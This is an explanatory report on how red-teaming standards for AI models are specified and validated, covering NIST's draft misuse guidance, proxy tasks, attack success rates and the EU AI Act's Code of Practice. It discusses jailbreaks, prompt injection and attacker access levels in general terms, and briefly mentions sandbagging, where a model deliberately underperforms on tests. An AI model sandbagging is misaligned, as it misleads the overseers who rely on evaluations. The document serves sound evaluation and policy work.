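# Standards for red-teaming AI models before public release: what they can specify and how they are validated

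## What a red-teaming standard is and what it means to validate one

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it in a structured way, with an adversary's methods, to find its flaws or ways to misuse it. Developers of large models commonly do this shortly before release. For example, a developer that has trained a chatbot to refuse help with breaking into computer networks might hire outside specialists to try to get that help from it. If they succeed, the developer can repair the weakness before the public gets the model. A red-teaming standard is a document that specifies how such a test should run: who attacks, what they try to obtain, how much of the system they can reach, how long they have, how they count successes and what they record.

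Suppose the developer hires two teams and gives them no standard. One team, five network-security experts, spends two weeks on the chatbot with its output filter switched off. They choose 20 forbidden tasks, try each one 50 times, and get usable help once on each of ten tasks. The other, a software company, uses an automated program to send 1,000 prompts from an old list to the public version, with the filter on. Another language model judges the replies, and the company reports a success rate of 3 percent. The experts could correctly report either 50 percent (10 of 20 tasks) or 1 percent (10 of 1,000 attempts). Nobody could tell from the two reports which team had found the bigger problem.

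This case is made up, but the difficulty is real. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate of harmful output always depends on the elicitation method, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling method as well as the model. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. In the simulations of *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), giving an automated attacker different instructions produced different attacks and revealed different harms. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a lack of consensus on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of these exercises, and a concern that some of them are more for show than for reducing risk.

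### The basic terms

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop misuse of a model, such as refusals learned in training, a filter on its inputs or outputs, or monitoring of accounts for suspicious use. A threat profile describes who might misuse the model, for what task, by what route and with what harm. For example, it might describe a lone amateur using the public chatbot or a criminal group with programmers and money. The access level is how much of the system the red team can reach, from the public interface to the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behavior).

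The grader is the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that the grader counts as successes. It means little until the reader knows whether it is a share of attempts or of goals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, examines whether two such rates can be compared.

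A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether a chatbot knows enough to plan a network intrusion. Red-teaming tests the safeguards, including whether an outsider can get that plan past the chatbot's refusals and filters. A model can be poorly protected but know nothing dangerous, or be very capable but well guarded. NIST, the American standards agency, covers capability in separate guidance. It is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about evaluating "uplift", which is roughly how much better people do at a task with AI than without it.

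Red-teaming also differs from ordinary security testing, in which specialists probe a company's computers for weak passwords or unpatched software. Someone can talk a chatbot into giving forbidden help without breaking into anything, just by sending it messages as any customer does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. Real systems are open to both kinds of attack, so a red-team report that finds no problems is no evidence that the model's weights are safe from theft.

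### Guidelines, standards and duties

People use the word "standard" loosely for voluntary guidelines, consensus standards and legal duties, which differ in how strongly they bind a company. A company can ignore a voluntary guideline without breaking any rule. A consensus standard is a text that companies, governments and researchers negotiate through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Companies choose whether to adopt it, unless a contract or a law requires them to. A legal duty applies whether or not the company agrees to it, and an authority can punish a breach. An instruction to let outsiders attack the model before release could appear in any of the three, but only a legal duty would give anyone the power to enforce it.

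Most of the American documents are voluntary and come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement, from units of weight to computer security. Its web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised 2026) lists its AI work as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practices. NIST does not regulate and cannot order a company to test a model, block a release or impose a fine, and its publications state this explicitly. Vassilev and colleagues state that their guidance sets no legal standard and lacks the force of law. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, likewise offers ten "voluntary key practices" for cases in which AI agents act outside their instructions.

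NIST's work on red-teaming began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. According to NIST, the order directed it to develop guidelines for AI red-teaming, create benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities and help make test environments available. A new body inside NIST, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), took on much of this work. In July 2024 NIST published a first draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, NIST AI 800-1, which includes recommendations for red teams. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute continued. On June 3, 2025, the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence", and by October the center had become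 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that agencies had only partly carried out the order by December. All three names refer to the same body, the US AI center.

The center's powers are as modest as NIST's. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a separate process with a classified benchmark and a voluntary review.

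### A vocabulary for attacks

On November 9, 2026, NIST published a draft of Special Publication 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), which many later standards may draw on. It classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. The draft succeeds the 2025 report by Vassilev and colleagues, which has the same title and nearly the same authors. NIST (2026) describes the new edition as focused on agentic systems, which are models that take actions with software tools as well as answer questions.

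The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative models, it lists four goals: making the system unavailable to others, making it perform wrongly, extracting private information, and enabling misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the model. Capabilities are the parts of the system that the attacker controls. These might include some of the training data, the model itself, or outside material that the model will read, such as web pages, but many attackers can only send queries. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has full information about the system; in a "black-box" attack, little or none; and in a "gray-box" attack, something in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. Testers use white-box attacks to see how a system stands up to the worst case.

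These terms make the two teams' reports easier to compare. Both teams looked for misuse by sending queries. The software company did black-box testing of the whole system, while the experts tested a system with one safeguard removed. A standard can now require each team to report these details in terms that readers will understand in the same way.

Without an agreed vocabulary, people may well interpret the same red-teaming standard differently. The networking company Cisco used to separate "jailbreaks", which defeat a model's restrictions, from "prompt injection", which inserts instructions that override the legitimate ones. *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that Cisco has merged the two because five researchers asked to sort the hardest cases would probably disagree. A standard requiring "tests against jailbreaks" would be ambiguous in the same way.

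Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave the attacker's intended misuse out of their vocabulary, since the same techniques serve many kinds of misuse. They also make no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable. A red-teaming standard has to get both from somewhere else, because a threat profile must include the intended misuse and a release decision requires a level of acceptable risk.

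### Five ways to check a standard

A company can follow a standard fully and still draw a false conclusion from the result. Validating the standard means gathering evidence about how often that happens. This evidence concerns both reliability, the degree to which repeating a test with the same or another team gives the same result, and validity, the degree to which the result supports the conclusion people draw from it. For example, a grader that mistakes long, technical-sounding refusals for forbidden help will make the same error every time, so the resulting attack success rate will be reliable but not valid.

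The easiest check is **expert and public review**, in which people who know the field read the text and look for what is missing or unclear. People from NIST, Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute wrote NIST's new draft, and anyone may comment on it until December 18, 2026. Review is good at catching omissions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that most testing is confined to English and that most AI experts overlook the risk from insiders, and a careful reader could spot either gap in a draft. But review can't establish whether two teams that follow the text will get the same answer.

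Validating a standard involves running the test more than once and checking whether independent teams get similar results. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports a related experiment in which language models attacked the same unchanging, vulnerable computer system in 400 runs. The share of runs that ended in full exploitation ranged from 25 percent for Qwen to 85 percent for Gemini, and results also varied considerably between runs of the same model. Skill did not explain all of the spread. Claude's rate was 61 percent partly because its service was sometimes overloaded and the test program did not retry. The figures do not carry over directly to red-teaming a model's safeguards, because the target was a computer system, but they suggest that a single run is a poor basis for any conclusion. The paper recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of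 attacker and target, which is enough to detect only large differences, such as about 50 percent against 86. Even when teams agree, they may have missed the same flaw, especially if they had the same training and used the same prompt list.

**Recovery of planted flaws** avoids this problem by supplying a known answer. Privacy researchers already do this, as Vassilev and colleagues describe, by inserting "canaries" (artificial, easily recognized examples) into a model's training data and measuring whether they turn up in its output. In a red-teaming version, a third party might weaken a safeguard in ten places without telling the testers, then count how many they find. Unlike an ordinary exercise, this gives a figure for what the team missed. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a team that recovers nine out of ten has shown only that it can find the kinds of flaws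 somebody thought to plant.

A red-teaming standard can also be validated by checking its **agreement with other measures** of the same thing. If a red-team test ranks one model as safer than another, a separate test with different methods should usually rank them the same way. Kaur's analysis shows why this matters more than a high attack success rate. If a procedure succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a single failure against a new model is strong evidence of safety, because failure is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the procedure succeeds against 90 percent of both, a failure is no evidence either way. A report that gives only the success rate against the model under test cannot distinguish these two procedures. Distinguishing them requires some models whose safety is known on other grounds, which is difficult because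 the other measures may be no better founded than the one being validated.

The most demanding check is whether red-team results **predict what people find after release**. It comes closest to what a developer wants to know but is hard to carry out. Developers repair many of the flaws that red teams report, so the prediction has to concern the flaws that remain, and some misuse after release never comes to light. Rare harms are also hard to measure with a limited number of prompts. Kaur calculates that if a model gives harmful output on 1 percent of prompts, 299 independent prompts reduce the chance of seeing none to below 5 percent. But finding no harmful output in 520 prompts does little to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate. This result has about a 59 percent chance of occurring at the higher rate and a 77 percent chance at the lower. If the two rates seemed equally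 likely before the test, the higher one still has about a 44 percent chance of being correct afterward. A clean report before release therefore predicts very little about the rarest and gravest harms, even if the team followed the standard faithfully.

Predictions of this kind also become outdated. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can achieve, and that an assessment can change when new attacks appear or the model improves. They suggest continuing to evaluate after release. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. A standard meant to pass this last check would therefore have to specify how long a result remains valid and which changes to the model require a new test.

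## NIST's draft guidance on misuse: nine recommendations for red teams

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is the second public draft of a set of voluntary guidelines from NIST, mainly for companies that build large general-purpose models. About two pages of it give advice on red-teaming a model's safeguards. A "dual-use foundation model" is one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The guidelines cover deliberate misuse, such as developing weapons, attacking computer networks or generating sexual images of children, but not accidents.

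NIST sets developers seven objectives: identify the potential misuse risk, plan to manage it, protect the model from unauthorized access, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose how they manage the risk. Each objective has a list of practices, and each practice comes with recommendations and examples of what to document. Practice 4.2, "Red-team safeguards", comes under measuring the risk, next to a practice on capability evaluations. Developers may substitute their own practices, but NIST suggests that they document these in similar detail and explain why they work at least as well.

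### The nine recommendations

The developer first sets a harmful goal. An "adequately resourced" red team then tries to achieve that goal, or complete a safer task that stands in for it, under realistic conditions of use. This is a stricter test than collecting bad answers. If the goal is to break into a network with the chatbot's help, a reply that discusses hacking in general terms does not count as a success.

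NIST advises choosing the team for its ability to succeed at the task. The factors it lists are expertise in the field, independence from the developer, diversity of perspectives and a lack of conflicting incentives. For example, an employee whose bonus depends on an on-time launch has a reason to stop looking for problems early. But independence is only one factor, so a developer could use a team of its own employees and still follow the guidance.

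The team should also get a clearly defined task, a metric for its success, and incentives and accountability for completing it. NIST does not specify the metric, so the network-security experts described earlier could report either that they got usable help on half of their tasks or that they got it in only 1 percent of their attempts.

The fourth recommendation is to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. The team will often have less, especially less time. NIST suggests compensating with extra resources or an easier task, for example by giving the team more access to the model or dividing a complex task into pieces. This is sensible, but nobody knows how many weeks of an attacker's time a tester saves by working with the output filter switched off, so the developer has to guess how much help the team needs.

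Information is easier to equalize. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and the developer should state what the team does not know about the design of the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a detailed argument that a model's safeguards are adequate, gives the example of a developer that puts its red team at a disadvantage by not showing it a description of the safeguards that will be made public at release.

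Testers need legal protection because they do things the terms of service forbid. NIST therefore suggests that developers consider waiving those terms and the testers' legal liability. Under a separate practice, it recommends that developers publicly promise not to sue or suspend outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

The seventh recommendation is to measure how much access an attacker would need, rather than treat access only as a condition of the test. The developer considers each level an attacker might have, from the public interface to the model's code and weights, and finds the lowest one at which the red team reaches its goal. If the team fails through the public interface but succeeds once it can retrain the model, the developer has some reason to think it can offer the model as an online service, and a strong reason not to publish the weights.

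NIST also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product. Without the first test, a low success rate with safeguards on is hard to interpret. If a team succeeds at 2 of 20 tasks on the protected model, the safeguards may have stopped nearly everything, or the model may have lacked the ability to help with more than two. A score of 18 of 20 on the unprotected model would point to the safeguards, and a score of 2 of 20 would point to the model's limited ability.

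The last recommendation concerns flaws in the safeguards that people discover after release. If someone posts a way around the safeguards online, an attacker needs no skill to use it. NIST tells developers to consider whether they would hear of such a flaw before the public does, and whether they could fix it quickly. A company can change a filter within hours if it runs its model as a service, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

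### Why a proxy task must be easy enough

Testers can't rob a business to find out whether a chatbot would help a robber, so they use a proxy task. Under NIST's draft guidance, the proxy must be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm, taking into account both the complexity of the task and any difficulty the safeguards add.

Suppose the developer fears that criminals will use its chatbot to break into the networks of small businesses, such as dental practices with old software and no security staff. For the test, it builds a network modeled on a bank's, which is harder to break into. Twenty testers try to get in using the chatbot. Several get it to give them forbidden help, but that help is useless against the bank's network, and all twenty fail. The developer wrongly concludes that its safeguards work, when the same help would have been enough to break into a dental practice.

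If the real task is at least as hard as the proxy, an attacker's chance of success at the real task cannot exceed the chance at the proxy, so an upper limit on the chance at the proxy also holds for the real task. Twenty independent failures at the proxy support a limit of about 14 percent, because 20 testers who each had a 14 percent chance of success would all fail only about one time in 20. This limit applies to real attackers only if the proxy is easy enough and the testers are at least as able as the attackers.

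The part of the rule about safeguards is easy to overlook. A developer might test a harmless subject instead of a dangerous one and train its filter to block both. If the filter has learned from 10,000 examples of the harmless subject but only 500 of the dangerous one, it may be harder to get past on the harmless subject, even though both require the same knowledge.

The rule protects only against false reassurance. If the filter has learned nothing about the harmless subject, every tester will get through, which satisfies the rule but doesn't test the filter. When testers fail at an easy proxy, that is good evidence of safety, but when they succeed, it may only mean that the proxy was too easy. A developer wants the hardest proxy that is still no harder than the real thing, and NIST offers no method for finding it.

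In an appendix for capability evaluations, NIST lists five ways a test task can relate to the real misuse. The list is also useful for choosing a red team's proxy tasks.

The test can closely match the misuse, as when testers attack a real computer system with its owner's permission. A safe proxy changes the task to remove the danger but still requires the same capabilities. NIST's example is making a harmless biological agent with properties similar to those of a dangerous one. Both kinds of test can satisfy the rule fairly easily, provided the safeguards treat the test and the real task alike.

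Testers can also try a single step of the misuse, such as repairing a simple flaw in a piece of malware. If the harm requires every step, no single step can be harder than the whole, so this kind of proxy satisfies the rule. This holds only if the attacker can't avoid the step, for instance by paying someone else to do it. Success at one step is also weak evidence of success at the whole. An attacker with an 80 percent chance at each of five independent steps completes all five only about a third of the time.

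Another option is a task that experts judge to be easier than the misuse, such as finding security flaws in short snippets of code instead of in realistic software. Failure at it suggests that the model poses no significant risk, even if the experts are unsure exactly how the two tasks relate. The weakest evidence comes from tasks that only require similar skills. These may be easier or harder than the misuse, so a model that fails one of them might still be capable of the misuse. NIST accepts distantly related tasks of this kind only where a large error would be tolerable.

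### One exercise, field by field

NIST suggests documenting two things for Practice 4.2. The first is a description of each exercise, covering the risks it addresses, its goal, the team's composition and expertise, and the resources, access and time the team had. The second is a high-level summary of the results, covering the level of success, the team's interpretation of the outcome and any other relevant characteristics.

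A hypothetical exercise shows how much these fields specify. A developer worries that three criminals with little technical skill might use its chatbot to break into small businesses' networks and extort the owners. It builds 12 test networks, each no better defended than a typical small business's, and asks a red team to get the chatbot to produce plans that a novice could follow to break into these networks.

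The scoring rules come from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Testers can submit any parts of the chatbot's output, from any number of conversations, as often as they like within a reasonable limit. They learn each submission's score and move on when it is high enough. They can take the tasks in any order and look for the easiest ones. Here a specialist scores each plan from 0 to 100, and the developer counts 70 as a success.

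| What the record should contain | Entry in the invented exercise | What NIST leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risks addressed | Extortion of small businesses by three unskilled criminals | How many threat profiles need an exercise |
| Goal | Plans for entering 12 test networks | The number of tasks, and how to show that they are easy enough |
| Team and expertise | Two network-security specialists, two people skilled at getting around refusals and two novices; four of the six are outsiders | Team size and the share of outsiders |
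| Resources | $5,000, the internet and other AI models | A minimum budget |
| Access | The public version, one without the output filter and one without any safeguards | Which versions a team must test |
| Time | 80 hours per person, 480 in all | A minimum number of hours |
| Level of success | 2 of 12 on the public version, 7 without the filter, 10 without any safeguards | The score at which a plan succeeds, and the number of successes that should stop a release |
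| The team's interpretation | Another week would probably have produced two more plans | What to do if the team and the developer disagree |

The record is much better than the two reports at the start, which nobody could compare. It shows that the model has enough knowledge to be dangerous, that the safeguards blocked eight of the ten plans it could otherwise supply, and that the testers were short of time. If the three criminals each worked 20 hours a week for six months, they would have 1,560 hours, more than three times as many as the testers.

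But the guidance has no criteria for deciding whether this test was good enough or whether 2 of 12 is a good enough result. A developer could have hired two people for an afternoon, filled in every field truthfully and followed the guidance just as closely. NIST leaves these judgments to the organization, which is supposed to act in proportion to the risk. It also acknowledges that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions, so a pass mark published in January 2025 would have had little evidence behind it.

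The fields also do not expressly include the model version, the number of attempts or the grader's identity, which another team would need to repeat the exercise. A careful developer could add them as "other relevant" characteristics. For capability evaluations, by contrast, NIST suggests describing the method in enough detail to reproduce it, including the prompts, the settings and any model used as a grader. Human red-teamers improvise, so nobody could reproduce their work as exactly as an automated test. Still, a high-level summary makes it hard to check whether a second team gets a similar result, which is one of the basic checks on a standard.

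### From the result to the release decision

Three practices under the objective of mitigating risk connect the red team's findings to the release. Under Practice 5.1, the developer should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, and red-teaming is one source of that evidence. Practice 5.2 covers the "residual risk" that remains with the safeguards in place. That risk depends partly on how the company plans to release the model, since an open release gives more people access than a trial with 100 customers, and perhaps deeper access too.

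Practice 5.2 also comes closest to a retest rule, saying that a developer that adds safeguards after finding a risk should "consider" another red-team exercise before release. In the invented case, the developer might train its filter to block the two plans that got through. If it then repeats the test with the same 12 networks and reports no successes, the filter may have improved in general, or it may only have learned to recognize those two plans. A new team with new networks could show which, but NIST doesn't specify who should do the retest, on what tasks or how soon.

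Under Practice 5.3, a developer that cannot manage the risk adequately should determine whether to modify or delay the release, for example by adding safeguards, taking more time to get a better estimate of the risk or offering the model to fewer people. NIST also suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the measured risk and the actual risk of release, because real attackers have more time, resources and knowledge than the red team and keep learning after testing ends. The margin should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain.

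NIST also wants the developer to record why it judged the risk to be within its own tolerance. Together, these suggestions imply that the developer should release the model only if the estimated risk plus the margin is no greater than the tolerance, though NIST does not write this as a formula. Suppose the developer estimates that its chatbot will contribute to 40 network intrusions a year and has decided to tolerate 60. Given the same red-team result, it would release the model with a margin of 10 but wait with a margin of 30. NIST specifies neither the margin nor the tolerance, so a company eager to release can choose figures that allow it.

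The definition of the margin changed between drafts. The first draft, quoted in *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (Titus and Langevin, 2024), defined it as the distance between the estimated risk and the organization's tolerance. The new definition is more useful in one respect, because developers can choose the margin's size based on how far the estimate might be wrong. But it no longer ties the margin directly to a limit, so a developer that reads only the definition could add a generous margin to its estimate and never compare the total with a limit.

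### Scaling the requirements to the attacker

The missing numbers could depend on the attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for red-teaming the security of AI laboratories, which tests whether intruders could steal a model's weights or a company's research secrets, or sabotage its computing work. It does not discuss how to test whether a chatbot's safeguards stop its users from misusing it.

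The proposal, published in July 2026, uses three classes of attacker. OC3 covers persistent groups that are not states, OC4 covers leading institutions with strong cyber capabilities, and OC5 covers states with very large resources. For each class, a specification would set the team's size and depth of expertise, the length of the exercise, the team's initial access to internal code and the complexity of the malware it may use. To imitate a state, testers would start with advantages such as an insider's credentials, physical access to buildings and full knowledge of the system. These advantages would compensate for a weaker team, as NIST suggests, but the specification would set them in advance.

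Gekker and colleagues also want deadlines for repairs and a requirement to retest each repair. As an example, they suggest two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, which are almost the only figures in the proposal. The proposal is a plan for writing specifications, so somebody still has to decide how many people and hours each class requires.

Their main argument also applies to NIST's draft. They write that vague guidance could let organizations give an exercise too few resources, impose unrealistic constraints on it and then claim compliance while remaining vulnerable. They concede that some organizations may reject requirements that are too rigid.

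Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI laboratories and governments, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit if others adopt its recommendations. RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, had independent reviewers examine the paper with this conflict of interest in mind. The priorities came from a wider group of experts. Their ratings placed the specifications second for cost-effectiveness, which combines importance, effort and how much others are already doing, but outside the top ten for importance alone.

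The same approach might work for misuse. NIST's appendix on chemical and biological risks already describes three illustrative attackers who do not work for a state: an organized violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It also suggests comparing attackers by their expertise, time, materials and ability to use AI models. A standard could attach a team size and a number of hours to each of the three profiles.

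A specification for misuse would probably have to scale with the number of possible attackers, as well as with skill and money. Stealing a model's weights may take one very capable intruder, but a public chatbot might face thousands of amateurs, each trying something different, and one of them may stumble on a weakness that six experts missed in two weeks. NIST includes the number of possible attackers among the things to consider in a risk assessment.

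### What the commenters wanted and what became of the draft

*Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that evaluation guidelines focus on desired outcomes rather than specific technical methods. IAPS wrote it before either draft existed, when NIST asked for information about its tasks under President Biden's order on AI. The recommendation is reasonable because methods in this field change every few months, and it may help explain why Practice 4.2 contains no numbers. But "an adequately resourced team could not do it" is a clear outcome only if people agree on what "adequately resourced" means.

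IAPS also asked for threat modeling, realistic simulation of persistent and well-resourced adversaries, and sufficient access, independence and resources for outside testers. The second draft includes versions of all of these. IAPS also wanted guidance that distinguishes the different kinds of red-teaming, since practitioners use the word for many techniques. NIST has done less on this request. Its glossary still has one broad definition, which covers discriminatory output and unforeseen behavior as well as misuse.

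Titus and Langevin, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a nonpartisan policy organization, made the most detailed of these comments on the text itself. They called the first draft's framework for red-team evaluations "particularly robust" and praised its emphasis on documentation and its advice on compensating for the gap between testers and real attackers. They wanted a broader approach to measuring misuse risk, more consistent language about when to halt development, and more detail on safeguards for the development phase. They pointed out that NIST gave no clear criteria for when a risk is "adequately managed", especially during development, and proposed a decision-making framework that would weigh the harm's severity, its likelihood and the feasibility of mitigation.

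Titus and Langevin also objected that the first draft did not distinguish a model's total misuse risk from its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond existing tools. NIST acted on this objection in the second draft. The accompanying notice, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists a clearer emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes. Other changes were the appendix on measurement, two long appendices on cyber and on chemical and biological risks, advice for companies other than the original developer, and text meant to make the guidelines usable for models with public weights. More than 70 experts had commented on the first draft.

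The emphasis on marginal risk makes red-team results harder to interpret. In the invented exercise, the chatbot supplied two usable plans despite its safeguards. If novices could have written equally good plans with a search engine, the marginal risk would be close to zero. Testing this requires a comparison group without the chatbot, which Practice 4.2 does not include.

The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, also responded to the first draft in September 2024 and reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In the second draft, developers still have to explain why they judged a risk to be adequately managed, but NIST does not provide the requested criteria for making that judgment.

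The draft seems to have stalled. NIST released it on January 15, 2025, and took comments until March 15. Five days after the release, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had supplied the draft's definition of a dual-use foundation model. NIST still included it in a list of current drafts dated March 2, 2026, but this is weak evidence that anyone was working on it, because the list also contains the superseded first draft and papers on other subjects dating back to 2019. As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have announced a final version, a replacement or a withdrawal.

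NIST has meanwhile drafted guidance on other kinds of tests. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of the next document in the series, AI 800-2, with comments due by March 31, 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced the latest draft, Special Publication 2400-801, on November 24. Judging by its number, SP 2400-801 may replace AI 800-1. The 2025 edition of NIST's vocabulary of attacks was AI 100-2 and its successor is SP 2400-102, so the same pattern would turn AI 800-1 into SP 2400-801. However, the new draft covers uplift studies, which differ from the red-teaming in AI 800-1. An uplift study could supply the comparison group that Practice 4.2 lacks, but a developer would still need a red team to test whether the safeguards hold.

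## European law and international standards: adversarial testing as a duty

NIST's advice on red-teaming is voluntary, but since August 2, 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable AI models in the European Union to attack those models and document the results. The legal text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to include adversarial testing aimed at identifying and mitigating "systemic risks". The sentence that creates this duty does not specify who should attack the model, for how long or with what access.

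A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from capabilities at the level of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of a code of practice for these rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples from July 2025. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the European Commission to address this.

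### Rigor, effort and safeguards

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to fulfill the duty. Companies that sign the Code commit to assessing at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A chatbot that helped three criminals break into one dental practice would not obviously fall under any of these, but it might if it let thousands of amateurs do the same.

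The rules for testing in Appendix 3 apply to all "model evaluations", which include capability evaluations as well as red-teaming. They require internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. A company might show this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions or figures for how often human graders agree. A test has external validity if its results are a good guide to the model's behavior outside the test, which a company might support by documenting how the test differs from real use. A test is reproducible if other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

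These requirements are stricter than those of NIST, which asks only for a high-level summary of a red team's results. But the Code lists the methods as examples, so a company could claim internal validity without checking whether its graders agree.

Signatories must also make a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do, which specialists call elicitation. They must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model, and must give the model the tools it will have in real use. Elicitation may involve retraining the model, allowing it more computing time per answer or rewording requests many times. The software company that sent 1,000 prompts from an old list would probably fail this requirement, since a determined criminal whose first request failed would try another wording. Signatories must also minimize the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately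 performs badly on a test.

How thoroughly a company must test its safeguards depends on how much its release decision relies on them. In the invented exercise, the model without safeguards supplied usable plans for ten of the 12 test networks, so the case for releasing it would rest almost entirely on the safeguards. A model that could supply no usable plans would need much less testing of this kind. The company must test the safeguards under attack, including attempts to talk the model out of its refusals or retrain it to stop refusing. It must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective later.

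### People, access and time

The Code contains several figures that affect testing, though few of them are strict limits.

| What the figure governs | Figure | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Time to design, run and analyze an evaluation | At least 20 business days | An example that suits "most" risks and methods |
| An evaluator's work experience in the field | 3 years | One of several indicative qualifications; a PhD or a widely used test method also counts |
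| A public call for external evaluators | 20 business days | An example of an adequate search |
| Random samples of inputs and outputs sent to the authorities | 5 per relevant evaluation | A minimum; the authorities can ask for more |
| Updated report on a company's most capable models | Every 6 months | A requirement with three exceptions, such as a model that has not changed |
| Delay that a company may impose on outsiders' findings after release | 30 business days | A limit, except where publication would be unusually dangerous |
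| Keeping the detailed description of the evaluations | 10 years after release | A minimum |

Twenty business days is twice as long as the network-security experts had in the opening example. If the six testers in the later exercise each worked eight hours a day, they would have 960 hours, compared with 1,560 for the three criminals they were imitating. The 20 days also include preparation and analysis, so the testers would have less than 960 hours for testing.

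The five random samples allow an outsider only a rough check of the grader's work. If a grader misjudges 10 percent of a model's replies, there is a 59 percent chance that five samples will contain none of the errors. For a closer check, the authorities would need to use their right to ask for more samples.

The Code does not specify the number of testers, tasks or attempts, or the success rate that should stop a release. In the part on theft of model weights, Samwald and colleagues define a non-state outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A similar description of the people who might misuse a chatbot would make it much easier to judge whether a red team was strong enough.

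The Code is similarly open-ended about access. Evaluators should get "adequate" access, which may include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Code for not specifying what appropriate access means in practice, and reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A company that gives its testers only the public interface could still argue that this was adequate for the risk in question, although it would have to describe the access it gave.

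### When a company needs outside testers

Unlike NIST's draft, the Code requires testing by independent external evaluators as well as by the company itself, unless one of two exceptions applies. The evaluators must know the field, have experience testing models, protect sensitive information and be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. The Code does not specify how much of a testing firm's income can come from one developer before the firm counts as financially dependent.

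Under one exception, a company that looks for qualified evaluators early and cannot appoint any may go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is a reasonable way to deal with a shortage of testers, but it gives companies little reason to make attractive offers, since the Code does not mention what they should pay.

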